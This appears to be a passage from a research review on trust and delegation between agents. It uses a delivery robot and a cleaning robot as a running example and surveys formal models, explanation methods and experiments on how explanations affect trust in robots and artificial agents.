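Open delegation requires more trust, but it can be more likely to succeed. Suppose there are two doors, and each has a 90% chance of being usable, independently of the other. If X names a door, the chance of favourable circumstances is 90%. If Y can choose, it rises to 99%, because only one door has to be usable. Even if X assumes that a bad choice by Y always ends in failure, X should leave the choice to Y if it is more than about 91% sure that Y will choose well.

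Y may also do something other than what X asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help. In literal help, Y does exactly what X delegated. In over-help, it does more without changing X's plan. In critical help, it achieves the result in a different way, and in critical over-help it both does more and changes the method. In hyper-critical help, Y serves an interest that X had overlooked, without carrying out the delegated action or fully achieving its result. Even well-meant over-help can cause a conflict. Suppose X has arranged for the guard to switch off the alarm on a second door and open that door. Y knows where X is going but not how X has divided up the rest of the plan, so after opening the first door it opens the second one too and sets off the alarm.

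### Supervision

X may still be held responsible for the parcel if Y leaves the door shut. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, adopt the legal principle that whoever acts through another has acted in person. In their logic, if X is responsible for Y being responsible for opening the door, then X is responsible for opening it too. X therefore has a reason to supervise Y. The logic is less useful for studying persistence, because it would be contradictory to say that Y was responsible for opening the door but didn't open it.

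In 2002, Castelfranchi and Falcone described supervision as feedback plus intervention. X finds out how the task is going and can step in if necessary. Here feedback might be a radio message giving Y's position at five past two, and intervention might be a reminder. X can do the checking itself, leave it to Y or a third agent, or do without it.

Supervision can replace trust in Y. If X could watch Y constantly and a guard was ready to open the door, X would have little need to judge whether Y is persistent.

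Supervision can also make up for trust that is too weak on its own. In the earlier example, X's degree of trust in Y was 0.54, just below the threshold of 0.55, and the weakest factor was persistence at 0.7. Suppose a reminder brings Y back on 40% of the nights when it would otherwise have abandoned the door. The chance that Y persists then rises to 0.82, and the overall degree of trust rises to 0.63. X can now take the corridor even though its estimate of Y without reminders hasn't changed, but it must also trust the radio.

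Supervision can also change how Y behaves, and so raise or lower X's trust in it. People who know that others are checking may take more care, or may resent the checks and make less effort. Frequent checks could also make a robot like Y more likely to drop the corridor, if it recalculates its whole round after every radio message. Burgess's formula for how often to check has no term for this effect.

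### Joint intentions and shared plans

Castelfranchi and Falcone start with one agent relying on another, while other theorists start with the team. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but only those in a convoy are doing something together.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, ask what would keep a convoy of two cars together. One driver leads until the other knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. A leader who realises they don't know the way after all has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops them from speeding off. A misunderstanding can also break up the convoy. If the second driver pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may think the other now knows the way and drive on.

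Levesque and colleagues' solution uses a "weak goal". In the notation used earlier, with MB for mutual belief between X and Y, Y has a weak goal that φ if:

[¬Bel(Y, φ) ∧ Goal(Y, Fφ)] ∨ [Bel(Y, φ) ∧ Goal(Y, F MB(φ))] ∨ [Bel(Y, G¬φ) ∧ Goal(Y, F MB(G¬φ))]

Y has a *weak goal* to achieve φ with X if Y is still trying to achieve φ, or if Y believes that φ holds or never will, and wants both agents to believe this. X and Y have a *joint persistent goal* if they mutually believe that φ doesn't hold yet and that both want it. They must also keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal until they mutually believe that φ holds, that it never will, or that their reason for wanting it has gone.

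Suppose the robots have such a goal, and Y's motor strains at five past two. Y concludes that it can't open the door and drops its intention, as it would have without the joint goal. But now it also has the goal of letting X know, so it sends a message and X can turn back to the courtyard.

Without messages, the values used earlier made the corridor worth about 1.7 to X and the courtyard 4. If Y always reports a dropped intention early enough for X to use the courtyard, the corridor is worth about 5.1, so X should now take it even though Y is no more persistent than before.

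Castelfranchi and Falcone treat persistence as a feature of Y's intention that X can believe in more or less strongly. Levesque and colleagues include persistence in their definition of joint commitment. Y may still stop trying to open the door, but it can't drop its part in the commitment without trying to tell X.

X still has to find out whether Y has this kind of commitment, so the definition doesn't remove the need for trust. X must also trust Y to report problems. Levesque and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the agents can always reach mutual belief eventually. But if Y has no radio signal in the corridor, X may take its silence to mean that all is well. Levesque and colleagues mention an expiry date as one way to end a commitment when the agents can't agree about the state of the goal.

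Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, explain teamwork without a special kind of joint intention. Team members need a mutual belief, which may still be incomplete, about how to do the task. Each must also intend that the whole task get done and that their partners succeed. In their example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make dessert together. Kate needn't know every step of Dan's recipe, but she shouldn't use a pan while he needs it.

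Grosz and Sidner's earlier version of the theory, which Levesque and colleagues had criticised with their convoy example, did not include the intention that a partner succeed. This intention also supports persistence. If Dan is about to give up on the lasagne because he can't find a dish, Kate has a reason to find him one. Strict delegation doesn't require X to help Y in this way, because X only undertakes not to oppose Y. In a shared plan, X would have a reason to push a trolley out of Y's way. Y's persistence would then depend partly on X, so X would have to consider its own behaviour when estimating it.

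Grosz and Kraus also allow a team or an individual to contract out part of a plan. Kate, for example, might have a mechanic change the oil as part of maintaining her car. The cleaning robot is more like the mechanic than Dan is, because it has agreed to open a door and needn't care what happens to the parcel afterwards.

### Appropriate mutual trust between people and machines

In the robot example, only X's trust in Y has mattered. In a team of people and machines, each side may have to trust the other. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, define trust as a belief about trustworthiness:

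T(X, Y) = Bel(X, TW(Y, X))

TW(Y, X) is how trustworthy Y actually is towards X. It depends on both agents, because Y may be more benevolent towards one partner than another. X's trust in Y is appropriate if it matches TW(Y, X), and mutual trust is appropriate if this is true in both directions.

Their example is a car that either a person or an artificial agent can drive. Normally the person drives and follows the agent's instructions, but the agent takes over when there is danger. To predict whether the driver will follow an instruction, the agent needs to know whether the driver trusts it, so it needs a belief about how trustworthy the driver believes it to be. The agent also needs to judge its own trustworthiness correctly, or it can't tell whether the driver trusts it too much or too little. Castelfranchi and Falcone's self-confidence belief requires only that Y think itself able, while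 appropriate trust also requires Y to be right.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues didn't test this formalisation, and parts of it are doubtful. They calculate trustworthiness as a weighted sum of ability, benevolence and integrity, so a kind and honest person who can't drive might still get a high score. They also propose that the agent over-trusts the driver if it rates itself more trustworthy than the driver. But a good driving system paired with a poor driver should rate itself higher, and by their definition its trust in the driver could still be appropriate.

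Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, studied machines' trust in their human teammates in two experiments. The first examined which actions could show an artificial agent how trustworthy a person was. In it, 54 people each spent ten minutes collecting products for two artificial agents in a simulated supermarket. After accepting a task, participants could complete it, falsely report it complete, or press a button to give up. Centeio Jorge measured commitment by the share of accepted tasks that people gave up, and linked it to persistence and keeping promises.

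To make people's behaviour vary, Centeio Jorge let one group see all the products from a distance. A second group imagined being friends with one of the agents, a third imagined a temporary job in which their pay depended on their personal score, and a fourth had no special conditions. Hardly anyone gave up in any group, so the measure of commitment did not correlate with people's ratings of their own integrity or with their success. People's overall ratings of their own trustworthiness did correlate with how many tasks they completed for one of the agents (0.3) and the share of that agent's requests they fulfilled (0.5).

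Participants had little reason to give up, because the tasks were short and feasible and they lost five points if they did. Some said they didn't see the agents as teammates. Of the 50 whom Centeio Jorge asked about their goals, 39 had tried to collect as many products as possible, and about half had looked for products that were easy to recognise or close by. Centeio Jorge concluded that people were weighing effort against reward, and that competence and willingness would be more useful to an agent than benevolence and integrity. The thesis combines competence and willingness with external factors in a planning table for human-machine teams, which Centeio Jorge evaluated through two expert interviews and a focus group.

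The second experiment tested what happens when a robot takes a person's willingness into account. In a simulated rescue, 72 people each completed two missions of up to five minutes, with a different virtual robot each time. One robot divided the work according to how willing people said they were to do different tasks. The other gave everyone the same division, which split the effort equally between the person and the robot. Only some participants could change the robot's plan before the mission.

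Water slowed participants down and set off beeping, and the instructions told them to imagine that they disliked it. On average, they rated their willingness to rescue people from water at 3.75 out of 6 and from dry ground at 5.78. They made an average of 0.37 changes to the plan that considered their willingness and 1.20 to the other plan. Among the 64 people who were more willing to do some tasks than others, 56% said they would be more likely to work again with the robot that considered their willingness, and 25% chose the other robot.

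But whether the robot considered people's willingness had no significant effect on their trust in it. Among those who could change the plan, trust averaged 5.04 out of 7 for the robot that considered willingness and 4.82 for the robot that didn't. Among those who couldn't, the averages were 5.03 and 5.06. Every team rescued all the victims in time, which may have kept trust high whichever plan the robot used, so the result doesn't rule out an effect in teams that sometimes fail. Missions were about 19 seconds shorter when people could change the plan.

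This experiment also provides little evidence about persistence, because participants reported their willingness just before a five-minute mission, which left it little time to fade. They rated considering their willingness as more important over a longer period, with an average of 3.4 out of 7 for a single mission of at most a day and 4.1 for a year with up to five missions a week. Over a year like that, a robot would have to ask more than once whether someone was still willing to go into the water.

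## The case that explanations can supply the beliefs

A robot can ask a teammate whether it is still willing to go into the water. The delivery robot, X, could also ask the cleaning robot, Y, why it opens the corridor door, and use the answer to judge whether the door will be open tonight.

Trust in an agent that acts on intentions consists mostly of beliefs about its mind. An explanation of the agent's action gives the goals, beliefs and preferences that led to it. So if the explanation is true, and X understands and accepts it, X acquires some of the beliefs that trust requires.

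*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) treats explanations and readable behaviour as two ways to help an observer correctly infer the agent's intention. Y could send X a message, or it could turn towards the corridor early enough for X to notice. The agent in this model also estimates what the observer thinks is driving it, and tries to keep the observer's picture close to the truth while still getting its work done. Y would then need to explain itself mainly when X is likely to be wrong, for example on Fridays, when Y's round leaves out the corridor. But Y can do this only if it knows about X, and in weak delegation it may not.

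### Which explanation supports which belief

X needs different information for each belief:

| X's belief | What Y would have to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | The goal behind its action | It opens the door at ten past two to mop the floor behind it |
| Persistence | The conditions under which it would stop | It will go to the lobby instead if someone reports a spill |
| Self-confidence | Its estimate of its own ability | It expects to manage the door nine times in ten |

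A stated goal can also support X's belief that Y will persist, because X can work out from it what would remove Y's reason to act, such as somebody else mopping the floor first. A stated intention is weaker evidence of self-confidence, since it shows only that Y doesn't expect to fail.

Explanations of failures are useful too. If Y explained why it had left the door shut, X would know which remedy to ask for.

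Most explanations concern something Y has already done, but X needs to know about tonight. Such an explanation is a good guide to tonight only if Y's reasons are likely to stay the same. If Y's software picks rooms at random, even a true account of last night's choice won't help. Y also can't warn X about a guard who shuts the door after Y has left, unless Y has found out about the guard.

### Explanations from a BDI agent's plans

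A BDI agent can generate explanations automatically, because its program contains its goals and the conditions on its plans. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) represents such a program as a tree. Each leaf is an action, with conditions that must hold before it and results that hold after it. Every other node is a goal. The agent achieves some goals by completing all the branches below them, and others by choosing one branch. A branch may have a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it.

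In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and the agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be there. Coffee from the shop is good but costs money. Today Ann is out, both cards are available and the agent has money. It fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full explanation has six factors:

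1. It wanted kitchen coffee.
2. It had its own card.
3. A staff card was available.
4. Ann was not in her office.
5. It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
6. It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The algorithm finds these factors by working up the tree from the action. It collects the goals above the action but skips any that only offer a choice, because wanting kitchen coffee is more informative than wanting coffee. It adds the conditions that made the action and the branches above it possible. For each option the agent didn't take, it adds the missing condition (such as Ann's absence) if the option was unavailable, or a preference if it was available.

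People often want to know why an agent did one thing instead of another. If someone asks the coffee agent why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two factors remain in the explanation: it had its own card and it preferred to use it. The explanation leaves out the goal of getting kitchen coffee because either card would have served it. It also leaves out the choice between kitchen, office and shop, which lies higher up the tree.

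How much shorter the explanation becomes depends on the alternative. By the same rules, the explanation includes all six factors again if someone asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, because those two actions share only the general goal of getting coffee.

Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees, each with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels, and two to five branches under each goal. For each action, a program compared the full explanation with the contrastive explanation for every valid alternative. When full explanations had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length, so the difference grew as full explanations got longer. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller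 and one for logistics. This evaluation measured only length, and Winikoff's trials with people had more mixed results.

A shorter explanation isn't always better for X. If X asks the question about the two cards, the answer leaves out Y's goal, which is the part of the explanation that supports a belief about Y's willingness. If X doesn't yet know why Y opens doors, it should ask for the full explanation first.

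Contrastive questions are more useful for judging persistence, because X can name the rival task that it worries might draw Y away. Suppose X asks why Y opened the corridor door last night instead of going to the lobby. If somebody had reported a spill and Y chose the corridor anyway, the explanation will include a preference for the corridor. X has good reason to think that a spill won't draw Y away tonight. If nobody had reported a spill, the explanation will include that fact, and X won't learn which task Y would have preferred.

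X can learn more from the same answer if it knows how Y's program chooses. Some programs check their options in a fixed order and take the first one available. If Y's program checks the lobby first, Y considered the corridor only because there was no spill in the lobby, so X should expect a spill there to draw Y away from the corridor.

Self-confidence can appear in these explanations if the programmer has made it a condition. Suppose the branch for the heavy door requires Y to believe that its motor is strong enough. If Y cleans another room instead and X asks why, the explanation will include Y's belief that its motor is too weak.

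### Intentions inferred from behaviour

Winikoff's method needs access to the agent's goals and plans. Many agents, including those that learn by trial and error, have no such plans to inspect. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, infer intentions from what an agent does. Their method needs only observations, so X could use it on a robot that has no information about X.

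An observer first describes each situation with a few simple statements, such as "Y is at the corridor door" or "someone has reported a spill". The observer then counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and what situation follows. These frequencies form a policy graph. Next, the observer proposes desires the agent might have. A desire, *d*, consists of a set of situations and an action that would fulfil the desire in them, such as turning the handle when at the door. The agent's intention to fulfil *d* from situation *s* is then:

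I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | the last situation in p)

Here p is a path from *s* to a situation where the agent could fulfil the desire, P(p) is the probability of that path, and a_d is the action that fulfils it. The sum covers all such paths except those on which the agent fulfils the desire earlier. So the intention is the probability that the agent will reach such a situation and then take the action.

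Suppose Y leaves its charger for the corridor on 70 nights out of 100 and for the lobby on the other 30. When it reaches the corridor door, it turns the handle 90% of the time. Y's intention to turn the handle, measured at the charger, is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. The observer sets a *commitment threshold* and attributes an intention only when this value reaches it. If the threshold is 0.5, the observer attributes to Y an intention to turn the handle.

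Now suppose someone had reported a spill on exactly those 30 nights. If the observer includes spill reports in the description, the charger counts as two situations, and the intention is 0.9 without a report and zero with one. X knows something about Y's persistence that it couldn't have learned from the 0.63.

A higher threshold makes the attributed intentions more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure reliability as the probability that the agent will fulfil an intention once the method has attributed it. They measure how much behaviour is explained as the share of time in which the agent has at least one attributed intention.

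The researchers tested the method on pairs of agents playing *Overcooked*, a game where two cooks make and deliver onion soup. They proposed three desires: to start a pot of soup, to add an onion to a pot already in use, and to deliver soup. They watched 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. In one kitchen, the method attributed an intention to one agent 77% of the time, with a 91% probability of fulfilment. In another, it attributed an intention to agents that specialised in delivering soup only about 15% of the time, because they spent most of the game apparently idle. Some agents couldn't reach the pots or the serving area, so none of the proposed desires fitted them. An observer would have to think of others, such as passing an onion across the counter.

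A high reliability score, such as the 91%, doesn't show that an agent intends anything. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculated the 91% from the graph itself, by averaging the intention over all situations in which it passes the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this average can't be lower than 50%. An agent that moved at random also had a high probability of fulfilling its attributed intentions, although it had such intentions less than 0.1% of the time in the kitchen for which the researchers report that frequency.

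A timeline of one game shows how an observer might notice a lapse. An agent holding soup was close to delivering it, but its partner had left an onion on the counter. The agent kept turning and interacting with the onion, which it couldn't pick up, and never delivered the soup. It had never been in that situation, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect it had learned to keep the counter clear. X would want to know about this kind of failure, but an observer can detect it only after watching the agent in the unusual situation.

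Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. They proposed safe desires, such as keeping to a lane or letting a pedestrian cross, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. With a threshold of 0.5, the method attributed an intention to the car 75.7% of the time, mostly for ordinary driving in a lane, with a 92.0% probability of fulfilment. It attributed an intention to let a pedestrian use a crosswalk only 1.0% of the time, with an 83.6% probability of fulfilment. The cases where the car didn't fulfil this intention weren't necessarily dangerous, since some of the pedestrians may have been in another lane or directing traffic.

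In one drive, the car's intention to keep to its lane stood at 0.993. The intention fell below the threshold when another vehicle cut in as the car was changing lanes, and rose again once the danger had passed. X could learn from such a record what interrupts an intention and whether the agent returns to it.

But the method explained the braking poorly. The best reason it produced was that braking had a 20% chance of slightly increasing the intention to move into the left lane. The car was presumably braking to avoid a collision, but the researchers hadn't included a desire to avoid one. An error in the map also made the method attribute an earlier lane change too late.

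Policy graphs can therefore give X evidence about Y's willingness and persistence, but this evidence has two limits. First, the measured intention is a forecast of what Y will do, so it falls if trolleys often block the corridor, even if Y is just as determined to open the door. Second, the graph contains nothing about Y's opinion of itself, so a robot that skips a door because it thinks its motor is weak looks the same as one that has no interest in the floor behind it.

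If a guard opened the door while Y was emptying its tank, the graph of observed actions would show that Y never turned the handle, but a log of open doors would not.

Contrastive questions are hard for this method because the observer may never have seen the agent take the alternative action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues think a full answer would require a causal model of the agent and its surroundings.

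### Robots that report their own abilities

An observer can't easily work out how confident a robot is, but the robot can report it. In *Endowing Robots with Self-Modeling Abilities for Trustful Human-Robot Interactions*, Castelfranchi, Chella and colleagues built this ability into NAO, a small humanoid robot. They started from Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory of trust, with a person as the trustor and the robot as the trustee.

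The robot's task was to carry a box to a given position. Its program divided the task into finding the box, grasping it and reaching the position, and paired each action with the relevant beliefs. Before walking, the robot compared its battery level with a minimum. If the level was too low, it said that its battery was exhausted and asked to charge. While carrying the box, it checked whether it had dropped the box and, if so, reported it.

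The trustor usually has to find out what the trustee can do, but here the trustee provides the means to judge that. However, the researchers demonstrated this with one robot, whose goal they had written into its code, and they didn't measure anyone's trust. The robot could explain why an action failed, but it couldn't yet ask for help with tasks beyond its knowledge or make a new plan by itself.

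X would rather hear about a problem at half past one than at ten past two. For that, Y has to assess its chances before it starts. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, propose a way of doing this, which they call machine self-confidence. The robot scores itself on five questions:

- Has it understood what the user wants?
- Does its model of the world match what it observes?
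- Is its method of planning good enough for this task?
- How likely is its plan to produce an acceptable result?
- How well has it done on similar tasks before?

Their example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. The truck has only indirect information about where the gang is. A human dispatcher, who doesn't know how the software works, sets a standard, such as arriving within a certain time without meeting the gang, and has to decide whether to let the truck set off. To answer the fourth question, the truck simulates its plan and compares the range of results with that standard. Its confidence is higher if the results exceed the standard by a wide margin, and it falls if the dispatcher adds a distant stop or shortens the deadline.

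The separate scores can reveal different problems. A truck that fully understands its instructions but has never made this delivery should report high confidence on the first question and low confidence on the last. Israelsen and colleagues show how to calculate scores for the third and fourth questions, and describe the others as harder to compute.

For the cleaning robot, such scores would distinguish a door that Y hasn't tried since its repair from one that Y expects to be too heavy. One trial run could settle the first case, but in the second X should plan another route.

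The check on Y's model might not detect that Y's map is outdated. It compares the map with what Y observes, and as long as Y skips the heavy door, it observes nothing that conflicts with the map. Y would then report with some assurance that it can't open the door. This report is still useful, because X can correct it.

A report of low confidence is also useful when X has no correction to offer, because X can go through the courtyard. A report of high confidence directly supports X's belief that Y thinks itself able, but X should check how often Y's earlier estimates were right before treating the report as evidence of Y's competence.

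### The conditions that would reverse a choice

These methods support persistence the least directly of the three beliefs. X can use Y's goals, preferences or past behaviour to infer some of the conditions under which Y would stop, but none of the methods requires Y to list them. Lumbroso (October 2026) proposes such a requirement in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, arguing that every important choice an agent makes on someone's behalf should come with the condition that would have changed it, in a form that a third party can test.

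Lumbroso is mainly concerned about people who delegate programming to AI systems and then approve work they don't understand. An agent might report that it kept the newer of two conflicting versions of a file. A reviewer can't tell from this sentence alone whether it is a true account or only a phrase that discourages further questions. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to something the team had removed, the reviewer can check that claim.

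The proposed record contains the options, the recommendation, the reasons for it, the agent's confidence and a "falsifier". In Lumbroso's example, the choice is how users of a phone app should stay logged in. The record recommends renewable access tokens over ordinary session cookies. The agent's confidence is medium to high, because the team hasn't built one of the necessary safeguards before. The falsifier names two events that would reverse the choice in favour of cookies: a security rule that access must end at the user's next request, and the replacement of the phone app with a website.

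Three of these parts correspond closely to beliefs in Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, though Lumbroso doesn't draw on their work. The reasons support willingness, the stated confidence supports self-confidence, and the falsifier supports persistence.

At half past one, Y's record might show that it plans to open the corridor door, but would go to the lobby if a spill were reported and would skip the corridor if someone had already mopped it. Suppose only these two events make Y drop its plan, and that one or the other happens on 30% of nights, which is why X has put persistence at 0.7 and its overall degree of trust at 0.54. With the record, X can check for both events before committing to a route. On the 70% of nights when neither has happened, persistence is close to 1 and the degree of trust rises to 0.77. X should take the corridor on those nights and the courtyard on the others.

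With the values used earlier, this policy is worth about 5.3 a night, compared with 4 for always using the courtyard. X gains because it now knows which nights to rely on Y.

People and agents often fill in the falsifier badly. Lumbroso reports an audit of ten such entries from actual use, all of which gave the consequences of being wrong instead of the condition for changing course. An entry saying that a mistake would waste a week's work doesn't help anyone predict when the choice would change. Similarly, Y's statement that the corridor will stay dirty if the door stays shut gives X little help in predicting when Y would change course.

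Lumbroso also proposes a way to test a record. Someone who sees only the record predicts whether the agent would choose differently if a particular fact changed. The tester then gives the same model the original task twice, once unchanged and once with the new fact, without showing it the record. For Y, the staff could file a test report of a spill and see whether Y leaves for the lobby. They could also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the door. Lumbroso hasn't yet run this test, so there is no evidence of how often predictions made from such records are correct.

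A choice also differs from an intention. A spill report at half past one might have changed Y's choice, but if the same report arrives at two o'clock, Y may already have stopped considering alternatives. A blindly committed agent would carry on to the corridor despite the report. To predict persistence, X needs to know which conditions Y keeps checking after it has decided. A record of the original choice may not include these conditions, but Y could easily add them.

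### Beliefs drawn from conversation

A trustor usually has to work out what someone intends from a conversation rather than from a record with five labelled parts. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, the 2025 pilot study, tested whether GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Gemma 2, all since superseded, could do this. The models read five invented conversations between a professor and Alex, who hopes to do a PhD. After each one, they described both people's goals, assessed the trust between them and suggested how to improve it.

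The prompt listed willingness, competence and safety (assurance that the other person poses no harm) as factors to consider, but not persistence or self-confidence. One of the researchers wrote the expected answers and scored the models from 0 to 3 on how closely their answers matched. For the first conversation, GPT-4o scored 3 on everything except willingness, where it scored 2. For the fourth, in which Alex has missed a second deadline, Llama scored only 1 on both willingness and competence, while Mixtral scored 3 on willingness but 1 on the level of trust. GPT-4o also wrongly attributed to the professor a request for a clear method, a mistake that these scores don't reflect.

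The scores are weak evidence of how well the models understood trust, because the standard was one person's reading. They are no evidence about persistence, which wasn't scored separately, although much of the story concerns it. Alex misses deadlines and finally gives up the PhD for a job in industry. GPT-4o discussed the missed deadlines under willingness and competence. After the last conversation, it raised something close to persistence without being asked, observing that the professor might doubt Alex's commitment to long projects.

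The fourth conversation also contains the kind of explanation that X would want from Y. Alex tells the professor that he spent too long trying to fix one part of the project and should have changed his approach sooner. His persistence kept him from finishing the task. He also says he thought he could solve the problem if he kept working on it, which suggests that he was confident in his ability and overestimated it.

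## What experiments show about explanations and trust

The cleaning robot, Y, could tell the delivery robot, X, why it opens the door, what would make it stop and how sure it is that its motor will work. Some researchers assumed that such information increases trust. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, reviewed 32 papers on robots and virtual agents and stated without qualification that revealing how an agent chooses its actions "builds trust".

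Later evidence suggests a much weaker link. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, so differences in explainability are associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of these studies used models such as neural networks and decision trees, which have no intentions to explain, so evidence about agents like Y has to come from individual experiments.

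### Full, contrastive and no explanations

Winikoff tested explanations generated from a BDI agent's plans on people recruited online. Each participant read six short scenarios, three about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. Each scenario described the situation and what the system did. One group also read a full explanation, a second read a contrastive one, and a third read none. When the robot mixed the batter by hand, for example, the full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer.

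Of the 161 people who responded, 30 failed at least one attention check. Winikoff excluded them, along with 27 people whose answers to two measures of trust were too far apart. That left 104, or about 35 in each group. After the three scenarios about each system, participants rated six statements about it from 1 to 5. These were the median trust scores:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
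|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last row has two figures because Winikoff reports the medians for full explanations in one order when comparing them with contrastive explanations and in the reverse order when comparing them with no explanation. The ranking of the three groups is the same either way.

Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones, both for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and for the drone (p = 0.04). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. Winikoff says in the discussion that full explanations reduced trust, but the difference between full explanations and none may be due to chance. The advantage of contrastive explanations over none is only one point on one of the six statements. With groups of 35, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about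 two thirds of a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a modest effect.

After each scenario, participants also judged whether the system had done what it should. Those who had read a full explanation were significantly less positive than those who had read none in two scenarios, one where the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and one where the drone flew to a charging station. The judgments of those who had read a contrastive explanation didn't differ significantly from those of participants who had read none in any scenario.

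When participants saw both explanations side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. The two groups that read explanations didn't differ in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail. In one scenario, contrastive explanations made people feel they understood the system better (p = 0.04), but with six scenarios, one such result could easily arise by chance.

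An earlier experiment found a disadvantage to explaining. Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, studied children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes, who used a health app with a virtual robot for about three months. The robot sometimes explained its suggestions by its beliefs and goals, sometimes in emotional terms, and sometimes not at all. Children followed suggestions to do a task, such as watching a video about diabetes, more often when the robot gave no explanation. This doesn't necessarily mean that they trusted the robot less when it explained itself, because a child who learns why the robot suggests a video can decide that the reason isn't good enough.

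### Why a full explanation might do harm

Winikoff suggests that an explanation may lower trust if it is too long or complex. The scenarios give this only limited support. The two full explanations that significantly lowered people's confidence in the system's choice gave four reasons each, while the one in the last scenario gave seven and had no significant effect. Length may still matter, since an effect can be real without being statistically significant.

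Kaptein and colleagues speculated that people may dislike being told what they already know. That fits the pancake scenario, since participants had just read that the pancake's first side was ready and that the robot had a spatula.

A third possible cause is that contrastive explanations can answer the wrong question. The contrastive explanation for flipping the pancake was only that the robot had a spatula, because the assumed alternative was tossing it. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would want to know that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that this may be why people preferred the full explanation in that case, but it can't explain why the full explanation did worse than no explanation.

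Another possibility is that the charging drone's explanation weakened readers' belief that it would persist with its task. The drone had accepted a request to guide a rescue worker and then flew off to charge. Its full explanation was that its battery was low, it had a goal of supporting rescue operations, it wasn't at the charging station and it had received no new requests. The explanation didn't mention the rescue worker, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether the drone had dropped the task. The survey didn't ask whether readers thought the drone would persist.

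The last two drone scenarios also have a flaw. The drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanations described its task as guiding the rescue worker. The contrastive explanations didn't mention a task, which may be part of why they produced more trust in the drone. The result for the pancake robot doesn't have this problem.

### Explaining intentions during teamwork

Winikoff's participants had nothing to lose if a system failed. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game in which they needed a robot's help with some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to come because it was helping somebody leave the building. Players couldn't see that it was doing this. It told half of them only that it was busy and gave the other half the reason. Either way, it became available again after 30 seconds.

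Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game. When the robot declined, average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 without the reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end, trust had recovered to 6.21 without the reason and 7.89 with it, a significant difference (p = 0.026). So the reason hardly reduced the initial drop in trust but seems to have helped trust recover afterwards.

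The results were less favourable on a 20-question trust scale that players completed before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.4 points without the reason and by 5.8 points with it. These falls are almost the same size, so the scale provides little evidence that the reason helped. Webb and colleagues do count the smaller fall as evidence for explanations, because only the larger one was statistically significant.

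The two messages also differed in more than the reason. The longer one was politer, and it said that the robot had to help someone else *first*, which implied that it still meant to come. Players who heard it may have recovered their trust because they believed the robot would persist in helping them. Neither the repeated question nor the scale's total score can show whether they believed this.

In another experiment, the problem was the agent's lack of persistence. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people played four short rounds of *Overcooked*, a soup-making game, with an agent that chose its next subtask again at every step. For some players, the agent announced its current choice, such as fetching an onion, in text or speech. Each announcement was true when the agent made it, but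 the agent could switch to another subtask a moment later.

Players rated their bond with the agent from 1 to 7. The average was 4.65 for the silent agent, 4.26 for the one that used text and 3.23 for the one that spoke. Differences between the groups accounted for about 28% of the variation in these ratings. The speaking agent was rated significantly lower than the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Several players in the text group didn't notice the messages at first. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.78), but this is weak evidence because the trust measure had only two questions, whose answers agreed poorly. Players with a silent agent scored 125 points on average, against 114 for the others, but this difference wasn't significant either.

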